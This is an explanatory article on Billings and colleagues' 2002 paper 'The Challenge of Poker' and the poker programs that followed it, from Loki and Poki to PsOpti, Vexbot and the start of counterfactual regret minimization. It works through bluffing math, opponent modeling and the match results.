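# "The Challenge of Poker" (2002): what Billings, Davidson, Schaeffer and Szafron said poker demands of a program, and what later programs showed

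## What the 2002 paper argued, and why poker differs from chess

*The Challenge of Poker* is a research article about Poki, a program that plays poker. Darse Billings, Aaron Davidson, Jonathan Schaeffer and Duane Szafron wrote it at the University of Alberta, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in January 2002. Most of that issue (volume 134) dealt with games, and the dblp bibliography also lists articles in it on chess, Go, shogi and backgammon.

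"The Challenge of Poker" argues in its abstract that poker is a good test-bed for artificial intelligence because players compete on partial knowledge, weigh risks and may deceive one another, much as people do outside games. It calls opponent modeling "essential to achieving high performance in poker". Opponent modeling means estimating how a particular opponent plays in order to infer their cards or profit from their errors. The abstract also reports that Poki, a program that builds a statistical model of each opponent, plays reasonably well, but that a world-class program would take considerable further research. What follows relies on that abstract and on the authors' other papers.

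The group had been arguing for some years that poker was a good test bed for research. In *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research* (1998), Billings, Papp and colleagues complained that chess and checkers had mostly confirmed that brute-force search works. They wanted a game closer to financial trading, business negotiation or forecasting, where the information is incomplete and some of it is false. Findler had earlier worked on and off for 20 years on a program for five-card draw, but they thought his simplifications removed much of what made poker worth studying. So they chose Texas Hold'em, the variant that decides the World Series of Poker. They wrote that it was an open question whether a program could ever play it at world-champion level.

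### The rules of limit Texas Hold'em

Each player receives two private cards and shares up to five public cards, dealt face up. Players bet in four rounds: after the private cards, after the first three public cards (the flop), after the fourth (the turn) and after the fifth (the river). A player can fold, giving up the hand and any chips already in the pot; call, matching the current bet (or "check" if there is nothing to match); or raise. In limit poker, bets are fixed at one unit in the first two rounds and two units in the last two, usually with up to three raises a round. In no-limit poker, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. If two or more players remain after the river, they show their cards, and the best five-card hand from the seven available wins the pot. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot without showing any cards. A full table usually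 seats eight to ten players, and a game between two is called "heads-up".

### Why the chess method fails

By 2002 programs had matched or beaten the best humans at several board games, though not at Go. Chinook, a checkers program that Schaeffer's team built at Alberta, narrowly lost a title match to the world champion Marion Tinsley in 1992 and took the title in 1994. In 1997 Logistello won all six games of an Othello match against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami. The same year IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat Garry Kasparov at chess with two wins, one loss and three draws. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, Billings (2006) thought people had read too much into that short match. He saw better evidence of machines' dominance at chess in 2005, when the program Hydra beat Michael Adams by five wins to none.

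All these programs used the same basic method. The program looks ahead through the game tree, a branching diagram of the possible moves and replies. It scores the positions where the search stops, using a formula that considers factors such as king safety and the pieces each side has left. It then works the scores back to the current position, taking the highest at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. Alpha-beta search speeds this up by skipping branches that cannot affect the result. Once one reply makes a move worse than an alternative already found, the program can skip the other replies to that move.

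This works only if each position has a value that the program can compute from the branches below it alone. That is not true in poker, a game of imperfect information, because a player cannot see everything that bears on the decision.

A heads-up player with two queens before the flop cannot see the other fifty cards, so the opponent may hold any of 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 combinations. Each combination is a different position in the game tree. The player would raise against a pair of sixes and back off against a pair of aces, but cannot tell which position they are in. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable positions an information set, and the player must choose one strategy for the whole set. A chess-style search would solve each of the 1,225 positions separately, and the player could not use the solutions without seeing the opponent's hand.

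The 1,225 holdings are also not equally likely, and how likely each one is depends on what the opponent would have done with it earlier. Someone who has raised twice probably does not hold a seven and a two, unless they raise with hands that weak. So the right decision on the river depends on strategy in parts of the game tree outside the branch being examined. Brown, Sandholm and Amos explain in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that states in imperfect-information games lack well-defined values, so the usual method of stopping the search at some depth and scoring the states reached does not carry over.

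Heads-up limit Hold'em is a much smaller game than chess, so size does not explain why poker is hard for programs. Billings counts 1,179,000,604,565,715,751 nodes in its game tree, or about 10^18. Tromp checked a random sample of two million chess positions to reach the estimate in the title of *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. (The gap would be wider if both figures counted game-tree nodes, since Tromp counts a chess position once however many routes lead to it.) Heads-up limit is smaller even than checkers, as Bowling, Burch and colleagues point out in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). Yet no program won a meaningful match against poker professionals until 17 years after the checkers program Chinook first took a game from Tinsley.

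Hidden information causes programs less trouble in some games than in poker, where the hidden part is most of the game. Scrabble players cannot see each other's tiles, but programs still surpassed the best humans at the two-player game with a perfect dictionary, a complete list of legal plays and some random sampling of what the opponent's rack might hold.

Billings adds three more complications. First, the random shuffle makes results so noisy that it is hard to tell how good a poker program is. Chance alone does not defeat a program, since backgammon programs cope with dice and play at least as well as the top humans. Second, folded cards stay hidden even after the hand is over. An opponent who folds may have had nothing, may have correctly given up a strong but losing hand, or may have mistakenly folded the winner, and someone trying to learn the opponent's habits cannot tell which. Third,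 with three or more players, alpha-beta's safe shortcuts mostly disappear, and players may collude. Even without collusion, a choice that makes no difference to player A can decide whether B or C wins.

### How often to bluff

If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon stop calling. In *Computer Poker*, an early survey of the field, Billings credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, with showing that any sound poker strategy has to include bluffs at a certain frequency. A very small game is enough to work out that frequency.

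The game comes from Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*. Two players, the bettor and the caller, have each put in 1 chip, so the pot is 2. The bettor holds either a certain winner or a certain loser and knows which, but the caller does not. The bettor can check or bet 1 chip. After a check, the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the caller either folds or pays 1 chip to see the cards. The bettor should always bet a winner, because checking it can never earn more. The interesting decisions are whether to bet a loser and whether to call.

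Suppose the caller folds a fraction f of the time. A bettor with a losing hand gets nothing by checking. Bluffing wins the 2 chips in the pot when the caller folds and costs 1 chip when the caller calls, so the average result of a bluff is

2f − (1 − f) = 3f − 1.

If f is above 1/3, bluffing makes money and the bettor should bluff with every losing hand. If f is below 1/3, bluffing loses money. At exactly 1/3, the bettor gains nothing by choosing to bluff or not, so a balanced caller folds one time in three.

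The same reasoning gives the bettor's side. Let x be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller who pays 1 chip wins 3 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 1 against a real hand, for an average of

3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1.

This is zero when x = 1/4, so a balanced bettor makes one bluff for every three honest bets. The 1/4 is a share of bets, not of losing hands. If winning and losing hands are equally common, the bettor bluffs with one losing hand in three.

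The figures change with the size of the pot. For a pot of K chips and a bet of 1, *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, a paper in *Management Science*, gives a calling frequency of K/(1 + K), which is 2/3 for the pot of 2 here and 5/6 for a pot of 5. Folding the best hand loses more when the pot is big, so fewer bluffs are enough to make calling worthwhile.

A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, as the rule "bluff with one loser in three" does. The balanced betting and calling strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's winnings are the other side's losses, playing an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In real poker the players take turns in the better seat, so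 over many hands a heads-up equilibrium player can expect at worst to break even. Chess doesn't require randomness, because every position has at least one move that no other move beats, and a player can make it every time.

### Not losing, and winning the most

So far both players have played correctly. The next table shows the bettor's average profit in chips per hand, after paying the ante, when the caller plays incorrectly. It assumes the bettor is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, and the numbers follow from Ferguson and Ferguson's payoffs.

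| How often the caller calls | Bettor bluffs with every loser | Bettor bluffs with one loser in three | Bettor never bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (too rarely) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 67% (balanced) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90% (too often) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The balanced bettor makes a third of a chip against every opponent, which is safe but forgoes some profit. Against the timid caller, bluffing with every losing hand earns half a chip. Against the stubborn caller, the best plan is never to bluff, and a bettor who mixed up the two opponents would do worse than the balanced bettor. Adjusting to an opponent is also risky, because if the timid caller notices and starts calling every bet, the constant bluffer's profit drops to zero.

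The caller's best choice also depends on the opponent. The caller should always call if more than a quarter of the opponent's bets are bluffs, and never call if fewer are. Billings uses a similar pair of opponents, one who bluffs far too often and one who hardly ever bluffs, to show why it is not enough in poker to "play well" and ignore the opponent. In chess, a player can beat weak moves with strong ones without knowing why the opponent is weak. Researchers have tried opponent modeling in chess, but it has not helped much.

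Billings distinguishes "optimal" play, in the game theorist's sense, from "maximal" play. In rock-paper-scissors, his example, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. If an opponent has played rock 100 times in a row, the equilibrium player keeps picking at random, while a maximal player switches to paper and accepts a small risk that the 100 rocks were bait. In poker, an equilibrium player can do better than break even, because some mistakes lose money against anyone. In the small game above, a bettor who checks a certain winner against a balanced caller gives up two-thirds of a chip on average. Still, Billings thought that even a fairly weak and simple strategy might break even against an equilibrium player, or lose only slowly.

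A poker program needs a model of its opponent even for a routine decision such as whether to call a bet. In a 1998 example from Billings and colleagues, a player on the river faces a $20 bet that brings the pot to $100, and has a 20% chance of holding the best hand. Calling wins $100 one time in five and loses $20 the other four, for an average profit of $4. With $60 in the pot, the same call loses $4 on average. The 20% is the hard part to estimate, and it depends heavily on how often this opponent bluffs. A program has to learn that quickly, ideally within 100 hands in Billings's view, while opponents hide most of their cards and change their style as they go.

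Whether opponent modeling is "essential", as the 2002 abstract says, depends on what counts as high performance. A heads-up program that played an exact equilibrium would not need to model its opponent to avoid losing, but a program meant to win as much as possible from weak players would need a good model. The Alberta group wanted to build the second kind. Billings's thesis includes a 2004 paper in which he and his co-authors call exploiting people's "highly non-optimal play" the key to defeating all human players. They also expected an exact equilibrium for Texas Hold'em to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, whose system could compute equilibrium strategies for much smaller poker games, had gone further in 1997 and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve the full-scale game.

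## How Poki chose its bets, and how well it played

Poki began as a program called Loki, which the Alberta group started in 1997. Both programs evaluated their own cards, inferred from the betting what each opponent might hold, and then chose whether to fold, call or raise. The group worked on whichever of these parts was weakest at the time, so it developed the methods below over several versions.

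### Judging the cards

There are 169 types of starting hand if suits matter only in whether they match. For each type, the group simulated a million games against nine random hands and recorded the average profit. Two aces did best, and a seven and a two of different suits did worst. Loki used this ranking to judge hands before the flop.

After the flop it calculated "hand strength", the chance that its cards currently beat a random opposing hand. Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998), in *Opponent Modeling in Poker*, give the example of a player who holds A♦ Q♣ when the flop is 3♥ 4♣ J♥. With 47 cards unseen, an opponent could hold any of 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 combinations. Ace-queen beats 628 of them, ties with 9 and loses to 444 (ace-king, and anything that makes a pair or better). Counting ties as half,

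HS = (628 + 9/2) / 1,081 = 0.585.

For several opponents, Loki raised this number to the power of the number of opponents. Against five, ace-queen is the best hand with probability 0.585⁵, or only 0.069. (This treats the opponents' hands as independent, which is not quite right because they come from the same deck.)

Hand strength doesn't account for the chance that a weak hand will improve. On the same flop, 5♥ 2♥ beats almost nothing, but any heart, ace or six would complete a flush or a straight. So Loki also calculated "hand potential". For each of the 1,081 possible opposing hands, it dealt all 990 possible pairs of turn and river cards and counted how often the lead changed. Ace-queen starts behind in 439,560 cases and finishes ahead in 91,981 of those. Once ties are included, its positive potential (Ppot), the chance of moving ahead when behind, is 0.208. Its negative potential, the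 chance of falling behind when ahead, is 0.274. When Loki looked only one card ahead, the figures were 0.108 and 0.145.

"Effective hand strength" combines the chance of being ahead now with the chance of getting there:

EHS = HSₙ + (1 − HSₙ) × Ppot,

where HSₙ is the hand strength adjusted for n opponents. Against one opponent, ace-queen gets 0.585 + 0.415 × 0.208 = 0.67. The formula leaves out negative potential, partly because betting is often the right way to play a hand that is ahead but easy to overtake, since opponents may fold before they can improve.

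The first version bet if its effective hand strength was above 0.5 and nobody else had bet. To decide whether to call, it compared Ppot with the "pot odds", the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. In their testbed paper, Billings and colleagues use the example of the ace-queen against five opponents. With one-card potential, its effective hand strength is 0.069 + 0.931 × 0.108 = 0.17 (the paper prints 0.15, which does not fit its formula), so Loki checks. One opponent then bets $10, two call and a fourth raises. Calling now costs $20 and the pot holds $175, so the pot odds are 20/195 = 0.103. This is just under the Ppot of 0.108, so Loki calls.

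That is a very close decision to base on the assumption that every opposing hand is equally likely, even after a raise.

### Guessing what the opponent holds

For each opponent, Loki kept a table with a weight for every pair of cards the opponent could hold. A weight of 0.7 for two aces meant there was a 70% chance that the opponent would have played as they had so far if they had been dealt two aces. To calculate hand strength and potential, Loki added up these weights instead of counting each possible pair as one.

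The starting weights depended on how many hands the opponent usually played. If an opponent called with 30% of hands before the flop, for example, Loki calculated how profitable a hand that player typically needed. It then gave clearly better hands a weight of 1, clearly worse hands 0.01, and the rest something in between. It never used zero, because people sometimes play hands they shouldn't.

After each later action, Loki multiplied the weights by a new factor. In the 1998 example, an opponent calls before the flop and then bets on 3♥ 4♣ J♥. From past behavior, Loki estimates that this player needs an effective hand strength of about 0.6 to bet, give or take 0.2. Hands above 0.8 keep their full weight, hands below 0.4 keep a hundredth of it, and the factor rises in a straight line between the two. These are five of the holdings that Billings and colleagues work through:

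| Opponent's possible cards | Weight before the bet | Effective hand strength | Factor | Weight after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A♣ J♣ | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| J♣ 4♥ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 5♠ 5♥ | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| A♣ Q♦ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Q♠ T♠ | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Jack-four makes two pair on this flop, but it stays unlikely because most players would have folded it earlier. Queen-ten was a good starting hand that missed the flop, and the bet makes it very unlikely. If these five were the only possible hands, the bet would cut the hand strength of Loki's ace-queen from 0.39 to 0.14.

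A "generic" model updates the weights in the same way for every opponent, while a "specific" model uses each opponent's own record. Loki's first specific model counted how often a player folded, called or raised in each of twelve situations, defined by the betting round and the number of bets the player had to call. This was crude because it did not distinguish betting into several opponents from betting after a lone opponent had checked.

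Denis Papp, who wrote the first version of Loki, described another fault in *Conclusions and Future Work*, the last chapter of his master's thesis (Papp, 1998). Every action, even a check or a call, made an opponent's average hand look stronger to Loki. He also thought Loki's hand-written betting rules were limiting its play and proposed replacing them with simulations.

### Probability triples and simulation

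The next version, Loki-2, used "probability triples" to fix the first fault. A triple gives the chances that a player with certain cards will fold, call or raise in a given situation. In *Using Probabilistic Knowledge and Simulation to Play Poker*, Billings, Peña and colleagues give the example of an opponent whose weight for two aces is 0.7. If the triple for aces is [0, 0.2, 0.8] and the opponent calls, the new weight is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the opponent raises, it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Loki-2 therefore treats aces as less likely after a call, but still allows for a player who is hiding a strong hand.

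Loki-2 could also use a triple to choose its own action. Given [0, 0.8, 0.2], it called 80% of the time and raised 20%, which made it harder to predict than a program that always did the same thing with the same cards. An expert still had to write the rules that produced the triples.

The second big change was "selective sampling", which estimated how much each action would win by playing out the rest of the hand many times. Peña Castillo's *Probabilities and Simulations in Poker* (1999) describes how the program dealt cards to an opponent who was still in the hand. It drew two cards and a random number between 0 and 1, and gave the opponent the cards if their weight was at least as large as the number. Otherwise, it put them back and tried again. A holding with a weight of 0.8 therefore came up eight times as often as one with a weight of 0.1.

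Loki-2 then played the deal to the end twice, once starting with a call and once with a raise, using triples to choose everyone's later actions. It repeated this with new cards up to 500 times, averaged the money won or lost after each first action, and chose the action with the higher average. Folding counted as zero, because money already in the pot is gone, so the program folded if both averages were negative.

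The number of trials was a compromise between accuracy and speed, because online play typically left at most two seconds for a decision. Peña Castillo found that 4.6% of the choices made after 100 trials changed when the program ran more trials, compared with only 0.5% of those made after 500.

Simulation also produced tactics that nobody had programmed. One was the check-raise, in which a player with a strong hand checks, waits for an opponent to bet and then raises. In Loki-2's simulations, this sometimes earned more than betting straight away.

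### Predicting an opponent's next action

By the time the group had rewritten Loki as Poki, the opponent model was again the weak part. In *Improved Opponent Modeling in Poker*, Davidson, Billings and colleagues tested whether a neural network could do better. They gave it 19 facts about the situation, such as the pot size, the number of active players and the opponent's last action. These fed four hidden units and then three outputs, for fold, call and raise. They trained a network on one player's recorded decisions after the flop, adjusting the strength of its connections to reduce errors, and then tested it on other decisions by the same player.

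Across seven players, the networks predicted the next action correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the old model. Because most actions in poker are checks and calls, always guessing "check or call" would also be right much of the time. For one opponent whose results the paper breaks down, that guess would have been right 62% of the time, compared with 86% for the network. The network correctly predicted only 57% of that player's raises.

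The network ran offline on recorded hands, and the group did not know whether it would be practical during play. They used it to find out which facts mattered. Two of the most important were the opponent's previous action and the amount the opponent had needed to call at that point. Adding just these two to the old frequency tables raised average accuracy from 57% to 72%, and Poki used the improved model when it played online.

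### Tests against other versions of the program

To reduce the effect of luck, the group dealt each hand ten times to a table of ten programs, rotating the players so that each got every set of cards once. They measured results in small bets per game (sb/g), where a small bet is the fixed bet in the first two rounds. They considered a gain of 0.05 sb/g large.

Opponent modeling helped from the start. In 1998, one copy of Loki with a specific opponent model played nine copies that did not update their weights after the flop. The modeling copy won about $5,000 over 100,000 hands with a $2 small bet, or 0.025 small bets per game.

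The later changes gained more. In each 25,000-game experiment, Peña Castillo seated two improved programs with eight copies of the old Loki. Using triples both to choose bets and to update the weights gained 0.085 ± 0.020 sb/g. An earlier test of the same two changes had measured a gain of 0.044 ± 0.024. Simulation alone gained 0.098 ± 0.038, and all three changes together gained 0.11 ± 0.035.

Some of the gain from simulation probably came from weaknesses specific to the old Loki. The simulating players were extremely aggressive, and Peña Castillo warned that their success against the old Loki could make simulation look better than it was. When she tested programs with simulation alone against a field that already used triples, they won 0.023 ± 0.044 sb/g, which is within the margin of error of zero. Programs with all three changes beat that field by 0.087 ± 0.038 sb/g.

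Self-play could also make a useful rule look harmful. In a 1998 tournament between versions of Loki, the program did much better without a rule that made it call with some borderline hands, but online the same rule made money. Loki tended to overestimate what people held when they bet, so it folded too often against them, and the extra calls helped to correct this. Copies of Loki bet more cautiously, so calling them was often a mistake.

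### Tests against people

The programs played people on an Internet Relay Chat server, where dealer programs ran the games and kept each player's running total. Anyone could join the entry-level game, and players who won enough could move up to a harder one. An early Loki roughly broke even over 12,000 hands in the entry-level game. Peña Castillo reports that the old Loki won 0.08 small bets per game, the version with triples won 0.11 over 25,703 games, and the version with both triples and simulation won 0.13 over 26,217 games. She gives no error margins, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.13 is weak evidence that simulation helped against people.

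Davidson and colleagues then compared Poki's opponent models at both levels. They usually ran each version for at least 20,000 hands.

| Poki's opponent model | Entry-level game (sb/g) | Harder game (sb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 | not tested |
| Generic | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Old specific model | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Improved specific model | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The entry-level results support the 2002 abstract's claim that opponent modeling is essential, at least for winning money from weak players. Poki broke even without a model, and the improved model more than doubled the old one's win rate.

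In the harder game the improved model showed no gain. Davidson and colleagues mostly blamed bad luck during one stretch of 6,000 hands, and estimated that the true rate was at least 0.12. They had found no other obvious cause in a log of 10,000 hands. But discounting a bad run after seeing the results is risky unless one treats good runs the same way.

They also found that better players might do well against the new model because it put a lot of trust in what opponents' actions seemed to show. A player could fool it by holding back with a strong hand and raising only in a later round. In many runs, Poki's win rate dropped noticeably after about 5,000 hands, apparently because the regulars had adapted. Poki adapted more slowly. Schaeffer, Billings and colleagues had already called Loki's models "far too slow to adapt" in *Learning to Play Strong Poker*, adding that a strong human may change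 their view of an opponent after a single hand.

Poki played all these games for play money, though Davidson and colleagues thought most people took them seriously. They put an average professional's win rate at 0.05 to 0.10 sb/g "in much tougher games", so Poki's 0.22 doesn't mean it played better than a professional. Its opponents ranged from novices to professionals, and the group could not control who sat down on a given day. The results show that Poki could beat the people who played on that server. They are good evidence that it was better than a typical casual player, but not much evidence about how it would do against experts.

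### Why the approach stalled

In the last chapter of his 2006 thesis, Billings reported that Poki had by then played tens of millions of games against people and had proved better than the average player. It had also outperformed Turbo Texas Hold'em, a commercial program with rules for thousands of specific situations. After more than 15 years of refinement, the commercial program still lost to average players once they had spent a short time learning how it played.

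Billings thought Poki had a milder form of the same problem. Its formulas used more detail than fixed rules, but they still reduced trillions of situations to a small number of cases, and two hands that the program treated alike could call for opposite actions. Adding a feature to fix one case could disrupt its play in others and force the programmers to retune the whole system.

His main complaint was that Poki was too predictable. It bluffed too rarely, and it too rarely played strong hands as if they were weak. Its bets therefore gave away its cards, and an alert opponent learned more with each round. The programmers could not just make it bluff more, because it would have lost money against typical opponents.

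Simulation had its own problems. If the program slightly overestimated how often an opponent would fold, raising could look best every time, and Billings often saw it raise constantly as a result. Errors also built up during a simulated hand because each action was a guess based on earlier guesses, so many simulated hands ended in ways that real ones rarely would.

Sampling hidden cards has a deeper problem, which Billings illustrates with bridge. Suppose the declarer, the player trying to make the contract, needs to capture a queen that either opponent may hold. One line of play works if the queen is on the left, and another if it is on the right. A program that deals out the hidden cards and then solves each deal does so with the queen's location known, so it picks the right line every time and reports a 100% chance of success. At the table, the declarer has to choose without knowing where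 the queen is, and the real chance is 50%. More samples do not help, because every one contains the same mistake.

A poker program would make the same mistake if it chose its play separately for each hand an opponent might hold, as a chess-style search would. Loki-2 avoided this by having each simulated player act only on their own cards and the public information. But it then had to use the triples to guess every player's actions, which caused the accumulating errors. The group later largely replaced selective sampling with a search that weighted each possible betting sequence by its estimated probability.

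Poki's predictability hurt it most in heads-up games. At a full table a bluff has to get past several people, so strong players bluff less and a straightforward style does fairly well. Against a single opponent, bluffs and traps matter much more. In 1998, the group had already left games with two to four players out of Loki's online results because heavy losses to strong or colluding opponents distorted the totals.

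Billings himself could beat Poki heads-up by more than 0.8 small bets per game, which is more than Poki would have lost by folding every hand. The two players take turns posting forced bets of half a small bet and one small bet, so always folding loses an average of 0.75 small bets per game.

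## Two-player limit poker: from the first equilibrium programs to Cepheus

Poki played two-player games so poorly that the Alberta group soon tried a different method for them. *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (Billings, Burch and colleagues, 2003) introduced PsOpti, a family of programs that aimed to play an equilibrium strategy regardless of the opponent. The name is short for "pseudo-optimal", because the group could not guarantee that its solutions were close to a true equilibrium. The group released one version to the public as Sparbot.

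The group computed these strategies with linear programming, a standard way to find the best values for many unknowns under linear constraints. In poker the unknowns are the probabilities of each line of play, and the solution makes each player's worst result as good as possible. Older versions of the method listed every complete plan a player might follow, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. In 1994 Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel found a formulation that grows only in proportion to the game tree, but it was still limited to games with fewer than about 10^9 nodes. Heads-up limit Hold'em has about 10^18, so the group solved an abstraction, a smaller game that stands in for the full one, with about 10^7 nodes.

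### Shrinking the game

The group made the game smaller partly by limiting the number of bets per round. Allowing three bets instead of four made little difference to the strategy, but allowing only two changed it radically. The group also used models that covered three of the four betting rounds.

The largest reduction in the game's size came from "bucketing", which groups similar hands so that the program plays them all the same way. PsOpti had six or seven buckets per player. Most of them ranked hands by strength, and one held weak hands with a good chance of improving, such as four cards to a flush. When the researchers solved the game with this bucket included, most of the bluffs came from it. That makes sense, because a player who bluffs with such a hand can still win if the opponent calls.

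The abstract game used buckets in place of actual cards, and dealing the turn meant moving from one pair of buckets to another according to a table of probabilities. Solving a model usually took less than a day and up to two gigabytes of memory. During play, the program looked up the solution's probabilities for its bucket and the betting so far, then used them to pick an action at random.

PsOpti1 beat every other program in the group's tests, but it won little from bad players. It won 0.047 small bets per game against Poki and 0.635 against a program that always raised. A simple adaptive program called Aadapti lost 0.251 per game to PsOpti1 but won 0.550 against Poki and 2.615 against the program that always raised. Human visitors to the group's website lost an average of 0.057 per game to PsOpti1 over 46,479 hands. One experienced player lost a 1,000-hand match and complained that "the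 bot has me figured out now", although PsOpti1 kept no record of how anyone played.

Billings later described several faults in these programs. A player with a medium pair would much rather see a two on the turn than an ace, but Sparbot used the same average probabilities for both. If the five public cards are A-K-Q-J-T in mixed suits, every hand ties, yet Sparbot might raise and then fold. Such blunders did happen, so the group added a second program to block them.

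He thought the most serious fault was probably a mismatch between the models used before and after the flop. Sparbot used its pre-flop solution to estimate which hands each player would still hold on the flop, then used that estimate to solve the later rounds. But a game can have many equilibria, and combining parts of two different equilibria does not necessarily produce another equilibrium. After two or three raises before the flop, Sparbot often folded to a single small bet even though the pot offered odds of seven to one or better, probably because the pre-flop model had overestimated the strength of the opponent's hand.

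Sparbot also never changed its strategy, so a patient opponent could try one predictable approach after another without being punished, and keep using whatever worked. Billings, who knew the design well, won more than 0.4 small bets per game from the later versions. He thought he could explain an effective counter-strategy to another expert in a few sentences.

### The Rao match and the problem of luck

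The strongest human to play PsOpti1 in 2003 was Gautam Rao, the biggest all-time winner in the oldest online poker game. They played 7,030 hands over several days. Rao took a lead, then lost 300 small bets in fewer than 400 hands, and was 200 behind after 3,700 hands. His very aggressive style usually scared people into folding, but PsOpti1 would call to the end with as little as jack high. He stopped to reconsider, then bet less aggressively and won 600 small bets over the next 1,100 hands. He finished ahead by 0.048 small bets per hand, or about 340 in total.

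That result does not show that Rao was the better player. The standard deviation of a single hand was 5.76 small bets, so the standard error of his average was

5.76 / √7,030 ≈ 0.07.

His long-run win rate could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.09 to +0.18. It takes about 55,000 hands to show with 95% confidence that a player winning 0.048 per game is really ahead. Kendall and Schaeffer likewise estimate in *Poker* that identifying the better player may take many tens of thousands of hands.

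To reduce the effect of luck, Billings and Morgan Kan developed DIVAT, the "Ignorant Value Assessment Tool" (the D is for Darse). For each betting round, DIVAT calculates how two players would have bet the same cards without bluffing or trapping. It compares each player's expected share of the pot after the real betting with their expected share after this baseline betting. The difference counts in favor of one player and against the other.

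In Billings's example, Alfred holds A♣ K♣ and Betty 7♥ 6♥. Before the flop, each puts in one more small bet than a baseline player would. Alfred's hand wins about 60% of the time, so he gains 0.60 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 small bets. He also gains on the next two rounds, but the last card gives Betty a straight and he loses 11 small bets. The last round doesn't lower his DIVAT score, because a baseline player would have lost the same amount there. The basic version of DIVAT scores the whole hand as 1.46 small bets in Alfred's favor.

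DIVAT analysis put Rao's advantage in the match at 0.011 small bets per hand, less than a quarter of what he actually won. His collapse before hand 3,000 was almost entirely bad luck by this measure. He lost an estimated 0.08 per hand before the flop, where he folded too often, and gained 0.074 on the flop. The DIVAT standard deviation was 2.11 per hand, which gives a standard error of 0.025 over the match. That is more than twice Rao's estimated advantage, so even after the correction for luck, the match does not show who was better.

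Rao himself thought the program needed one more thing: "Once you add opponent modeling to it, it will kill everyone."

### Vexbot and the folding trap

The group was already working on such a program, Vexbot, which it described in 2004. Vexbot searched through the ways the rest of a hand could go. At each of the opponent's decisions, it weighted folding, calling and raising by how often this opponent had chosen them after the same betting. For continuations that ended in a showdown, it estimated its chance of winning from the cards the opponent had shown in similar situations. It could choose the action with the highest average profit, which approximates a best response, the strategy that wins the most against a particular opponent.

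Billings gives an example from the last betting round. The pot holds 4 small bets, Vexbot bets 2 and the opponent raises. The records suggest that 20% of such raises are bluffs and 80% are good hands, though not the very best. Folding leaves Vexbot down 4 small bets for the hand. If it calls, it will have put in 6 of the 12 in the final pot, so with probability p of winning, its average result is

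12p − 6.

With a middling hand that beats only the bluffs, p is 0.2 and calling yields −3.6, slightly better than folding. With a hand that also beats half of the opponent's good hands, p is 0.6 and calling yields +1.2. If the opponent never bluffed, calling with the middling hand would lose 6, so Vexbot should fold it.

This method suffered from a shortage of data, because each player can reach a showdown through 6,561 different betting sequences, and most of them are rare. Vexbot therefore combined similar sequences, such as those with the same total number of raises, and gave more weight to recent hands.

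Vexbot beat every other program in a 2004 tournament in which each match lasted at least 40,000 hands. It won 0.601 small bets per game from Poki and 1.042 from a program that always called, which was close to the maximum possible. It won 0.052 from Sparbot, and a later version won 0.145. The tests against people were much smaller. Vexbot beat three intermediate players and lost 0.022 per game to an expert over 3,739 hands, which is too few hands for a firm conclusion.

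In one match of 300,000 hands against PsOpti4, judging by the DIVAT analysis, Vexbot seems to have needed about 80,000 hands to find a winning approach, though in other runs it took only a few thousand. It learned, without being programmed to, to raise heavily on the flop at a small loss and then bluff on the river, where PsOpti4 folded too often.

Vexbot could also misjudge an opponent and be unable to correct the error. If it decided that an opponent bluffed slightly too rarely, it might start folding all its borderline hands. It would then no longer see what the opponent had been betting with, so it could not discover its mistake. Billings called this a "folding trap". A strong player could exploit such overreactions by changing styles, and Billings compared Vexbot's play to that of an overly emotional person.

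Still, he preferred this line of research. In 2006 he wrote that a perfect equilibrium player would probably beat top humans only slowly, and perhaps by too little to cover the casino's fee on each pot. He thought the surest way to beat the best players was to "actually try to win", which meant adapting to them. An equilibrium strategy would still be useful as a safe default while a program studied a new opponent. His argument was partly practical, because he had only crude approximations of an equilibrium.

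### Counterfactual regret minimization

Within a year, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced a much better way to approximate an equilibrium in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. In their method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a program improves by playing against itself. After each round of self-play, it calculates each action's "regret", which is how much better that action would have done than the strategy the program used. It adds up the regrets from all rounds and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, a rule called regret matching.

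In the small betting game from earlier, for example, suppose the bettor starts by bluffing half the time with a hand that is sure to lose, and the caller folds half the time. By the earlier formula, bluffing earns 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 chips on average. Checking earns nothing, so the bettor's half-and-half strategy earns 0.25. The regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking. Only bluffing has a positive total regret, so in the next round the bettor bluffs with every losing hand.

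The caller also learns from the first round. A third of the bets were bluffs, which made calling profitable, so the caller always calls in the second round. Every bluff then loses 1 chip, while checking would have lost nothing. This raises the total regret for checking to 0.75 and leaves the total for bluffing at 0.25, so the bettor bluffs with 25% of losing hands in the third round.

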